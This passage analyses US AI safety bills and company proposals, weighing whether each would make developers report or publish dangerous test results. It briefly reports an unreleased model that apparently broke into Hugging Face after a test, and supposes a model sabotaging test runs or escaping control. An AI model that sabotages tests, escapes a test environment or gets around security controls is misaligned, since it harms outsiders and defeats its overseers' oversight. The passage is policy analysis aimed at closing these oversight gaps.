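Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would probably not have covered it. The bill applies only to incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test, and an unreleased model carried out most of it. The testing exclusion may be meant to protect honest testing, but it makes no exception for a test that harms an outsider. The bill could keep that protection by excluding what a model does inside a test environment and covering anything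 it does after getting out.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to requiring reports of bad test results. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Because developers would have to report only what they discover, they could avoid reporting a dangerous capability by not testing for it, so this bill would need minimum testing standards more than the others do.

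The earlier example of an unreleased model that sabotages 12 of 100 test runs shows how far apart these bills are.

| Bill | Who outside the company would learn of the result |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Under Secretary, in a quarterly summary, and a verification organisation if the developer is one of the largest |
| American AI Security Act | Probably nobody, unless the developer decided to release the model |
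| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department within seven days, if its rules counted sabotage as a dangerous capability |

None of the four would clearly give the result to the public.

Two senior Democrats have made broader proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some test results might qualify. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require executives to certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and would have the government test high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The threat of perjury charges might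 make executives question their staff more closely, but readers would learn little about individual tests from a certificate.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a legal duty for developers to design against catastrophic risks and a government power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that they had published no text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

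### What the companies and campaigners want

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked Congress for mandatory rules, and Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The testing requirement answers the objection that a reporting duty alone discourages testing.

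Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the draft covers. The register would list evaluators but not tests, so readers would still not know which tests a company had begun. The reviews' value to the public would depend partly on what the evaluators could publish.

The draft would limit what the government could do with a bad result. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. These limits would protect Anthropic from hasty officials. They may also make developers less afraid to test,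 since the government could not block a release over an ordinary bad result.

OpenAI published its own list of requests on 9 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the list includes common protocols for testing and independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. OpenAI also wants compulsory alignment tests before release.

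The proposed testing requirement would come too late for a model that causes trouble inside the company, as OpenAI's did in July. The notice requirement could cover such a model. As Stanciuc describes them, neither would require a company to publish its results.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial reason to support mandatory rules, which would also bind competitors that now publish less than they do. This is a reason to look closely at what the two companies' proposals leave out, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

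The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has focused on internal use. Its October framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The requirement overlaps with the usage questions in Charnock and colleagues' list, and would give the federal government more information about work that release reports describe late or not at all.

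None of these proposals, as published or reported, includes a public register of tests. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of developers. Adding each developer's tests to that list would be a small change to the bill, though deciding which tests to include would take more work.
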